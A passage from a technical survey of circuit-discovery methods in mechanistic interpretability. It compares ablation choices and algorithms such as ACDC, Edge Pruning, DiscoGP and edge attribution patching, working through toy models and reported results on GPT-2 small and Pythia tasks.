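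$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the average, to find $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of different constants. This does not apply to values from a matched corrupted prompt, which depend on the clean prompt because the two share most of their words.

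The comparison used IOI in GPT-2 small. The first column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each alternative, for the median head or MLP layer. The second column gives how much lower the loss was for the best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation than for the best ones under each alternative.

| Alternative | Optimal loss as a share, single component | Reduction in loss, 1,000-edge circuit |
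|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | not given |
| Average over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 62% |
| Value from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 88% |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 32% |

According to Li and Janson, spoofing causes most of the damage that the first three methods measure. The term "resampling" is ambiguous, as the last two rows show. Some papers use it for a matched corrupted prompt and others for a random prompt from the same task, and the results differ greatly.

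Optimal ablation also makes the published IOI circuit look better. Under it, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the published circuit's, whereas under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because the published circuit came from careful manual work. This reasoning holds only if the circuit is close to right, and Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit still failed to reproduce many of GPT-2 small's errors under optimal ablation. Constants fitted to IOI prompts can also preserve whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name repeats, so they could hide the same heads as the early IOI average.

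For factual recall, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them, as Meng and colleagues had. They then restored attention outputs at the last token in windows of five neighbouring layers. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best window under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. With the constant, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each had effects above 8% on their own, which makes it more practical to test layers separately.

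The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each set of layers to maximize its recovery, though they checked the results on facts they had not used for fitting. The low values elsewhere are more convincing, because those layers were fitted the same way and still recovered almost nothing.

Optimal ablation is less clearly helpful for finding edges. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with three kinds of replacement value and measured the average gap in faithfulness between circuit and model over many circuit sizes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.03 with corrupted values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. However, this comparison favours corrupted values, because the benchmark also used them to evaluate the circuits. In a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, they could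 check the edges directly. There, the chance that a true edge ranked above a false one was 0.73 with corrupted values, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimal constants.

The compute required is a further limitation. The best constants depend on which edges the circuit contains, so a method that removes edges one at a time would have to refit the constants for every candidate circuit.

No replacement value solves the problem of backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. The chance that an IOI backup head ranked above another head was 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, the best of four replacements. A ranking that accounted for other ablated heads raised that chance to at least 0.941 with all four.

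### Ablating nodes or edges

Ablating only the nodes outside a circuit leaves every edge between the remaining nodes intact, including edges the circuit leaves out. In the IOI circuit, for instance, a previous-token head could still send its output directly to a name mover. The score therefore measures whether the chosen heads are sufficient, but provides little evidence about the connections between them.

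*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It searched for circuits in five Pythia models on an induction-like task. The model sees five tokens, a target, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Each circuit was scored twice, once keeping only the selected edges and once keeping all outgoing edges of any node with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Under that test's rule, selecting a single edge from a layer 4 head in GPT-2 small would restore all 261 of the head's outgoing edges, so an edge-level method can get credit for edges it didn't find.

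Scores on edges are more sensitive to the replacement value, because the test ablates so much of the model. With corrupted values, the circuits in the four larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With averages over the corrupted prompts, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%. With zeros, the larger models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. The task was to complete a Python function's documentation. Two circuits, one with 64 edges in Gemma 3 1B and one with 512 in Llama 3.2 3B, worked when the ablation used corrupted values but scored 0.00 when it used averages. However, a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92 with averages, so a small circuit doesn't always depend on the ablation used to find it.

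### How far the published circuits' scores move

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit came from ablating nodes, using averages, and keeping each head only at its specified positions. Miller and colleagues' retest with edges, described earlier, gave a substantially higher score. They also varied three other settings:

- Using values from individual three-name sentences lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
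- Ignoring the specified token positions lowered it.
- Computing the averages from more three-name sentences raised it.

The score was also higher when the subject came before the indirect object, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John".

Even with the settings fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the full model gives the right name a logit only slightly higher than the wrong name's, because the score then divides by a number close to zero. The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a score of 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging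 percentages also gave much higher scores on the real prompts.

The score of the circuit for athletes' sports changed even more. Miller and colleagues counted how often the right sport had the highest logit of the three. Replacing everything in the model with averages gave about 33%, the same as guessing. With values from a corrupted prompt outside the circuit, it scored 0%, far below its score with averages. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated edges supported a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate the lookup, not the full circuit.

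Distributed behaviours are especially vulnerable to this effect. Take the sum model with ten heads that each add 0.4 to the logit difference, and suppose a circuit keeps four of them. If the other six are set to zero, the logit difference is 1.6 and the circuit gets the answer right. If they take values from a prompt with the opposite answer, each contributes −0.4, the total is −0.8, and the circuit gets it wrong. Mueller and colleagues use a normalised score that corrects for this:

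$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$, $m(M)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are the logit differences of the circuit, the full model and the model with everything ablated. The four-head circuit now scores 0.4 either way. The correction is exact only when contributions add up, and it doesn't help if the tester reports accuracy alone.

### Settings to report with any score

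- **Graph:** the nodes, whether head inputs are split, whether edges are separate for each position, and the total number of edges.
- **Prompts:** the templates, the corrupted versions and their answers, and whether the test excludes prompts that the full model gets wrong.
- **Replacement value:** its type and, for averages or fitted constants, the number and kind of prompts behind it.
- **Ablation:** whether it applies to nodes or edges, at which positions, and whether it removes the circuit or everything else.
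- **Metric:** the order of averaging, the spread across prompts, and the scores of the full model and the fully ablated model.

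## Finding edges by removing them

The most direct way to find out whether a behaviour depends on an edge is to ablate it and see what changes. But a circuit is a set of edges, and GPT-2 small has far too many possible sets to test them all. One solution is to test the edges one at a time and never restore one after removing it. Another is to give every edge an adjustable switch and let an optimiser set all the switches together.

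### ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced, tests edges one at a time. It starts with the full graph and works backwards:

1. Go through the nodes in order, from the output to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Give the edge its value from the corrupted prompt, as well as every edge removed so far, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the output now diverges from the full model's. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

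The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes edge $e$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

ACDC's threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. At a threshold of 0.02, it would accept a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.01, for a total increase of 1.

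The KL divergence also penalises changes in either direction, which the logit difference does not. When Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to keep the logit difference high instead, it did not recover IOI's negative name movers at any threshold. Some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, so they no longer described the model's behaviour.

### ACDC on the toy models

The two toy models from earlier show how ACDC handles small contributions and redundancy. For simplicity, suppose ACDC removes a head's edge whenever doing so lowers the logit difference by less than 0.5.

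In the sum model, removing the first head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3.6. This drop is below the threshold, so ACDC leaves the head out. Removing the second head lowers the logit difference by another 0.4, to 3.2, and so on until all ten heads are gone and the logit difference is zero. At a threshold of 0.3, ACDC would keep all ten heads, and no threshold produces a circuit of intermediate size.

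In the saturating model, removing the first head changes nothing because the other one still reaches the ceiling, so ACDC removes the first head. Removing the second head would then lower the logit difference by 4, so ACDC keeps whichever head it visits last. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the first removal has no effect. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads, built so that either head was enough. ACDC kept only one of them.

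Using the KL divergence changes the result for the sum model but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model chooses only between two names, so that a logit difference of 4 gives the right one a probability of 98%. Removing one head then raises the divergence by only 0.002. Each further removal raises it by more; the sixth adds 0.050, and the seventh would add 0.072. At a threshold of 0.0575, which Conmy and colleagues used for one of their IOI circuits, ACDC would remove the first six heads it visits and keep the last four. The ten heads are identical, so which four stay in the circuit depends only on the order in which ACDC visits them.

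Backup components cause less trouble. Suppose head B contributes only when head A's output is missing from its input. Cutting the edge from A to the logits leaves the edge from A to B intact, so B stays inactive and the logit difference falls by the full 4. ACDC therefore keeps A's edge to the logits and removes B's, which correctly describes the normal computation. Ablating all of head A would have activated B and hidden A's effect.

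Chen and colleagues propose recovering both heads of a redundant pair by testing each edge in both directions. They corrupt the edge in the clean run and also restore its clean value in the corrupted run. In the saturating model, restoring either head alone brings back the full answer, so both stay in the circuit. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of edges, and the two kinds were about equally faithful. But in the sum model, restoring one head adds only 0.4, so this method would also miss all ten heads at a threshold of 0.5.

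### Recovering the IOI circuit

To score ACDC on IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to turn Wang and colleagues' diagram into a list of edges. Where the diagram connects two classes of heads, they connected every head in one class to every head in the other, through the query or the key and value. They also added all connections between these heads and the MLP layers, the input and the output. The resulting list has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's edges.

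This list is more detailed than the evidence supports, because it treats all pairs of heads in two connected classes alike. Conmy and colleagues expect it to include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones. On their 50 test sentences, all from one template, the reference circuit had a KL divergence of 0.44 and a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads. All nine are among the published 26, so none of the heads is a false positive, but they come from only three of the seven classes. The paper is inconsistent about which three. One passage lists previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, while another says that the circuit has no previous-token heads.

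Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 gave a larger circuit of 443 edges, including some from previous-token heads and negative name movers. It also contained heads outside the published 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call these extraneous, though some may be part of the computation that the published circuit leaves out.

### Scores against other circuits

A single threshold gives only one circuit, so Conmy and colleagues tried many and plotted a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. For each threshold, the curve shows the share of reference edges the method found and the share of all other edges it wrongly included. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing.

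"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two methods that select nodes and keep every edge between them. Subnetwork Probing learns which nodes to keep, and the head importance score uses gradients to rank them. Besides IOI, the test tasks included docstring, in which the model completes a Python function's documentation, and Greater-Than, in which it completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

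| Setting | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence, corrupted values | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Subnetwork Probing, same setting | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Head importance, same setting | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| ACDC, task's own metric, corrupted values | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, zeros | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |

ACDC does best in the first setting, but the choice of metric or replacement value matters more than the choice of method. Because so few edges belong to the circuit, a method with an AUC of 0.869 can still include more false edges than true ones. Wrongly including just 5% of the edges outside the IOI reference would add about 1,600 false edges, more than the whole reference contains.

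ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where it returned 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges cover all five types of component in the published circuit, but only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the reference list. This run used the task's own metric, for which the AUC was just 0.461. One well-chosen threshold can therefore give an excellent circuit even when the method does badly across the full range of thresholds.

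On the docstring task, ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the 37-edge reference, but neither can do the task. The full model's average logit difference is 0.48, compared with −1.6 for the reference and −1.7 for ACDC's circuit, so both circuits favour the wrong answer. A 258-edge ACDC circuit does the task, with a logit difference of 0.58, even though it resembles the reference less.

For induction, Conmy and colleagues compared circuits by size and KL divergence on ordinary web text, without a reference circuit. They ran ACDC on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which has 305 edges by their count. For circuits with more than about 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than the other two methods. One of its circuits contained both of the model's known induction heads and a previous-token head. Even on this simple task, the results depended on the order in which ACDC visited the heads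 within a layer.

As a control, they also scrambled the model's weights so that it could no longer do induction, then searched for a circuit anyway. A method that can still reproduce the original behaviour is probably finding circuits that don't exist. All three methods did much worse on the scrambled model, but with zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing and the head importance score still made some progress towards reproducing the behaviour. This suggests that these two methods are more prone to false discoveries.

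### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the one-by-one search with gradient descent. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and learns a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. Each node's input follows the earlier formula for running a circuit, except that the switch $i_{uv}$ on each edge can now take any value from 0 to 1. An edge at 0.7 carries 70% of its clean value and 30% of its corrupted value. Because the output changes smoothly with the masks, gradient descent can adjust all of them together to minimise

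$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and $t$ is the target. The target rises gradually from zero during training, and the method adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep $s$ close to it. Random noise in the masks encourages them to settle at 0 or 1, and a final step rounds any that remain in between. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node its own mask, because with edge masks alone the method struggled to remove enough edges.

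A learned mask has an advantage over ACDC when many contributions are small but unequal. In a version of the sum model, five heads add 0.5 each and five add 0.3, and ACDC visits the larger ones first. At a KL threshold of 0.0575, it removes four of the larger heads, because the first removals change the output little. Each later removal would raise the KL divergence more, so ACDC keeps three of the smaller heads. This leaves one large head and three small ones, with a logit difference of 1.4. The best circuit with four heads has four large ones and a logit difference of 2.0. A learned mask can find it because the penalty for keeping an edge is the same for every head, while the gradient towards keeping an edge is larger for the larger heads.

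Redundancy is still a problem. In the saturating model, lowering both masks doesn't reduce performance until they add up to 1, when one head is enough. Keeping the second head therefore doesn't improve the objective, and the masks' starting values and the noise determine which head remains.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. With one template, they were about equally faithful, except at high sparsity, where Edge Pruning was better. With 30 templates, the gap was much wider. An Edge Pruning circuit without 98.8% of the model's edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit without 96.8%, so it used 2.65 times fewer edges. They suggest that judging edges one at a time works well enough on a simple set of prompts but not on a varied one. This table compares circuits of equal size, each with about 3.4% of the edges:

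| Prompts used for the search | ACDC: KL divergence | ACDC: time | Edge Pruning: KL divergence | Edge Pruning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| 400 | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | 0.22 | 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC's circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. ACDC's running time doubles when the number of prompts doubles, because it runs all of them for every edge it tests. Edge Pruning uses a fixed number of training steps, each on a small batch. The scores come from about 36,000 separate test prompts, so they don't simply reflect overfitting.

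Edge Pruning's improvement over ACDC almost disappears when the methods are scored on agreement with the published circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues compared nodes because, in their view, the manual studies had identified important components but not the edges between them. On IOI, Edge Pruning had an AUC of 0.826 and ACDC 0.811, while on Greater-Than, ACDC led by 0.960 to 0.925. A tester who used only these scores would miss a large difference in faithfulness.

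They also removed each of a circuit's edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, then compared the effects. Every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges had no effect in the model and a small one in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacked backups. In the saturating model, an extreme case, removing only the surviving head has no effect on the full model, but that head is essential in the circuit. The comparison takes little compute once the search is done, and it can point to places where a method has kept only one of several interchangeable edges.

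### The cost of learning masks

The main drawback of learned masks is their memory use. In an ordinary transformer, all the components at a given depth read the same residual stream. With separate edge masks, each node reads a different mixture, so the software must store every earlier output and recombine them for each node. Bhaskar and colleagues still applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on a Boolean expression evaluation task. The method found a circuit with 1,041 edges (coincidentally the same size as the IOI reference) that scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

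A fast approximate method can save time by discarding most edges before a slower method tests the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does this and reports a 46% speed-up with no loss of faithfulness. The first stage has to be reliable, because the second can't recover an edge that the first has discarded. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks for nodes instead of edges, from whole layers down to single neurons. This gives finer detail about the components but doesn't test connections separately.

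### DiscoGP and circuits that work alone

ACDC and Edge Pruning normally give removed edges their values from a corrupted prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that this test is too lenient, and require the circuit to work with everything else set to zero. On IOI, they found that the signals on corrupted edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the clean ones, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They conclude that the corrupted edges still carry a lot of task-related information. However, a well-matched corrupted prompt is supposed to change very little. The similarity shows that the corrupted signals preserve general information about the sentence, but not that they contain the answer.

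Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks for edges, for individual weights, or for both. On each training step it uses masks of exactly 0 or 1, but computes gradients as if they were continuous. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should give a high probability to the answer that the full model chooses.
- **Completeness:** the rest of the model, without the circuit, should do no better than guess among the possible answers.
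- **Sparsity:** the circuit should keep as few edges and weights as possible.

The completeness term addresses the problem with the saturating model. If the circuit contains only one of the two heads, the other head can still produce the answer from outside the circuit, and the term penalises this. Including both heads removes the penalty, so the optimiser will keep both if completeness has enough weight relative to sparsity.

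With zero ablation in GPT-2 small, the edge-only version of DiscoGP did far better than ACDC:

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Factual recall | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual recall | DiscoGP | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.3% |

Guessing gives 50% on IOI, so ACDC's circuit did no better than chance. But the comparison is uneven, because ACDC searched with corrupted values while DiscoGP trained for the zero ablation used in the test. The last column shows that the model fell to chance on IOI without ACDC's circuit, even though that circuit couldn't do the task. Setting a few hundred edges to zero can evidently break the model even when those edges don't capture its mechanism, so a low score for the rest of the model is weak evidence that a circuit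 is complete. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also describes joint optimisation as generally better than one-by-one search and DiscoGP as the best performer, but it too uses zero ablation by default.

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the published IOI circuit is missing essential parts. DiscoGP's circuit includes every MLP layer and more early-layer heads than the published circuit, but leaves out many of the published heads in later layers. The circuits differ partly because zero ablation requires the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting a name at all. Neither list of edges is suitable as ground truth for evaluating the other.

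The factual recall circuit kept about the same share of edges as the IOI circuit, but those edges involved 84% of the model's nodes, compared with 19% for IOI. A method that selects only nodes would therefore include most of GPT-2 small in the factual recall circuit. Information about edges is most valuable for circuits like this, because it can narrow down the computation when a list of components can't.

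### A trained policy for removing edges

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one *policy*, a network that chooses which edges to remove from GPT-2 small. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion.

For each behaviour, a gradient-based estimate first reduces the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. The policy can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, cut all of one node's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. After each cut, one forward pass measures the circuit's normalised faithfulness $f$, which is based here on KL divergence and equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 with every edge cut. The policy receives a reward for removing edges and a large penalty if $f$ falls below a target.

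Khadka compared the trained policy with the smallest ACDC circuit that reached $f = 0.9$:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: $f$ | ACDC: passes | Policy: edges | Policy: $f$ | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 0.90 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 0.96 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 0.94 | 4,383 | 464 | 0.98 | 2,529 |
| Capital of a country | 113 | 0.72 | 5,171 | 650 | 0.89 | 2,364 |

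On IOI, the policy needed about a fifth as many forward passes as ACDC but returned a circuit more than five times as large. The sizes are not directly comparable, because the policy aimed for a higher faithfulness than 0.9. Khadka acknowledges that ACDC usually finds smaller circuits and that the policy saves no computation overall. Training took about 600,000 passes. At the average saving across the ten behaviours compared, the policy would have to find circuits for roughly 100 behaviours to save that many. These figures also leave out about 40,000 passes of extra training for each behaviour outside the training set.

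ACDC performed worst on capital cities, the only factual recall task in the comparison. Khadka concludes that ACDC can't capture this behaviour faithfully, but the study tried only three thresholds, none below 0.001. As in the sum model, many contributions could each fall below the threshold and still matter together. A lower threshold might have produced a larger circuit that was faithful.

Khadka left out induction, usually the easiest target, because the candidate set would have needed about 16,000 edges, half of those in GPT-2 small, to contain a faithful circuit. Khadka attributes this to the circuit being diffuse. But edges enter the candidate set in order of estimated importance, so the set would also need to be this large if the estimate ranked a few essential edges too low.

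## Estimating edge importance from gradients

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge it tests. Gradient methods estimate the results of all those tests from a few runs, which makes them practical for large models. The estimates assume that the model responds linearly to a change, and they can be badly wrong where it doesn't.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), the method that the position-aware variant described earlier extends. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $\delta = z'_u - z_u$, the difference between the sender's corrupted and clean outputs. If $m$ is the metric, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

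$$m(x_v + \delta) \approx m(x_v) + \delta^\top \nabla_{x_v} m,$$

and the last term is EAP's estimate of the effect of patching the edge.

One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every $z'_u$, and another on the clean prompt gives every $z_u$. One backward pass from the metric then gives the gradient at every input. Since $x_v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, a small change to it has the same effect whichever node caused the change, so the same gradient applies to every edge into $v$. In GPT-2 small, the scores of all 32,491 edges are therefore dot products between 157 output differences, one per sending node, and 445 gradients, one per receiving input.

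Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's score over many prompt pairs, sorted the edges by absolute value and kept the top $k$. They compared the resulting circuits with the reference circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring. EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. In the docstring model, which is small enough to patch every edge, the real effects explained only 27% of the variance in EAP's scores. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. The outliers they examined all involved edges from the embeddings. EAP may therefore be better at separating important edges from unimportant ones than at measuring their effects. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the match with the reference.

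EAP also can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient on the clean prompt is zero for every edge.

### Gradients in the toy models

In the sum model, the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit that a head adds. Corrupting a head changes its output by −0.4, so EAP predicts a drop of 0.4 in the logit difference, which is exactly right.

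In the saturating model, the two heads write a total of 8 on the clean prompt, far above the ceiling of 4. A small change to either head has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and both heads score 0. On the corrupted prompt, the total is 0 and the gradient is 1, so both heads score 4. The scores on both prompts match the results of real patching, so they are not approximation errors. But the clean prompt gives no evidence that either head matters, and the scores on the corrupted prompt add up to twice the behaviour.

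Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings and $N$ is the number of steps, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_v} m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{N}(e - e')\right).$$

Suppose both heads' outputs grow linearly as the blend moves from corrupted to clean. Together they reach the ceiling halfway, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and each head scores $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The two scores now add up to 4, the effect of ablating both heads.

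| Score, ignoring sign | Each head, sum model | Each head, saturating model | Total, saturating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradient at clean prompt | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP, gradient at corrupted prompt | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of ablating all heads together | – | – | 4 |

The result depends on moving both heads at once. If one head's output moves from clean to corrupted while the other stays clean, the total never falls below the ceiling, and the integrated gradient is 0. EAP-IG therefore divides a joint effect among the edges that produce it, rather than estimating each edge's individual effect.

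A few steps give only a rough average. With five, the gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each head scores 1.6. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have been enough, but two were not. They also tried averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, which would give each head a score of exactly 2 here. EAP-IG clearly beat this simpler method on only one of six tasks.

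### Faithful circuits and misleading overlap

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of up to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and up to 2,000 where smaller ones were not faithful. As a third method, they measured the effect of patching every edge and selected edges by those scores. This shows how well EAP would do if its estimates were perfect.

EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8. The gap appeared when edges were scored by logit difference, but not when they were scored by KL divergence. Averaging gradients helped little on IOI, perhaps because the corrupted prompt changed only the second "John" to a third name.

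EAP-IG helped more with factual recall. The task was to complete prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" with the country, and the corrupted prompt named a different capital. EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP's at every size tested. Real patching had no clear advantage over EAP-IG on this task.

EAP-IG's advantage comes from roughly the first 50 edges in its ranking, where it agreed with real patching better than EAP did. Whether a circuit works at all can depend on a few of these edges. In a task on matching verbs to subjects, EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Across all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from real patching, and EAP-IG's errors in predicting patching effects were almost as large as EAP's.

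The same problem makes overlap with a reference circuit an unreliable score, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still lack an essential connection. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%.

Overlap also can't show whether one circuit can perform another's task but not the reverse. The circuit for capitals and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit scored 0.2 on categories, probably because the category circuit was much larger.

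High faithfulness needs checking too. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but neither of the circuits based on real patching came close to full faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done this by leaving out important heads that oppose the answer.

Like patching, all these methods depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid that choice by looking for directions that gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. Their method matched or beat EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in two small models, but it ranks heads and MLP weight matrices instead of edges.

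### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) identified two reasons why attribution patching, the version of EAP for nodes, misses important components. The first is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to a query or key barely changes that weight, but substituting the corrupted value may change it a lot.

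Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's on the clean prompt. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted key lowers the difference by 8, to −2, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient at the clean prompt predicts a fall of only 0.02, about a fortieth of the real change. Induction heads and name movers attend by matching queries to keys, so this error can affect essential edges in both circuits.

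AtP\*, the corrected method, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key. It then multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This removes the error from approximating the softmax linearly, but everything after the softmax is still estimated linearly. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second failure occurs when a component affects the output through routes whose effects have opposite signs. Suppose its direct effect is −3 and its effect through a later layer is +2.5, for a total of −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 20%, the two cancel and the component scores zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking gradients through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer with the opposing route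 gives a score of 3, and the average becomes about 0.27, which is still below the true magnitude of 0.5 but no longer zero.

Scoring edges instead of nodes avoids some of this cancellation, because a component's direct edge to the logits has its own score. But effects can still cancel within a single edge's score. For example, an S-inhibition head's edge into a name mover's query affects the answer both through the name mover's direct effect on the logits and through the negative heads that respond to the name mover.

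Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on nodes in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using an IOI prompt and a factual prompt about which country a city is in. On the factual prompt, recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking layers mattered less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. For attention components on a set of prompts, they recommend recomputing attention but not blocking layers.

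To check for components that the estimate missed, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and compare the average effect of subsets that include a component with that of subsets that don't. In the saturating model, the answer disappears only when a subset contains both heads. If the test includes each head with probability $p$, each gets a score of $4p$, or 2 when $p$ is one half. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a bias because they want the effect of patching one node, but it is useful for finding redundant components.

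### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among its components layer by layer. It does this mainly by treating parts of the computation as constants during the backward pass, such as the divisor in layer normalisation. For an activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, it holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, so the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

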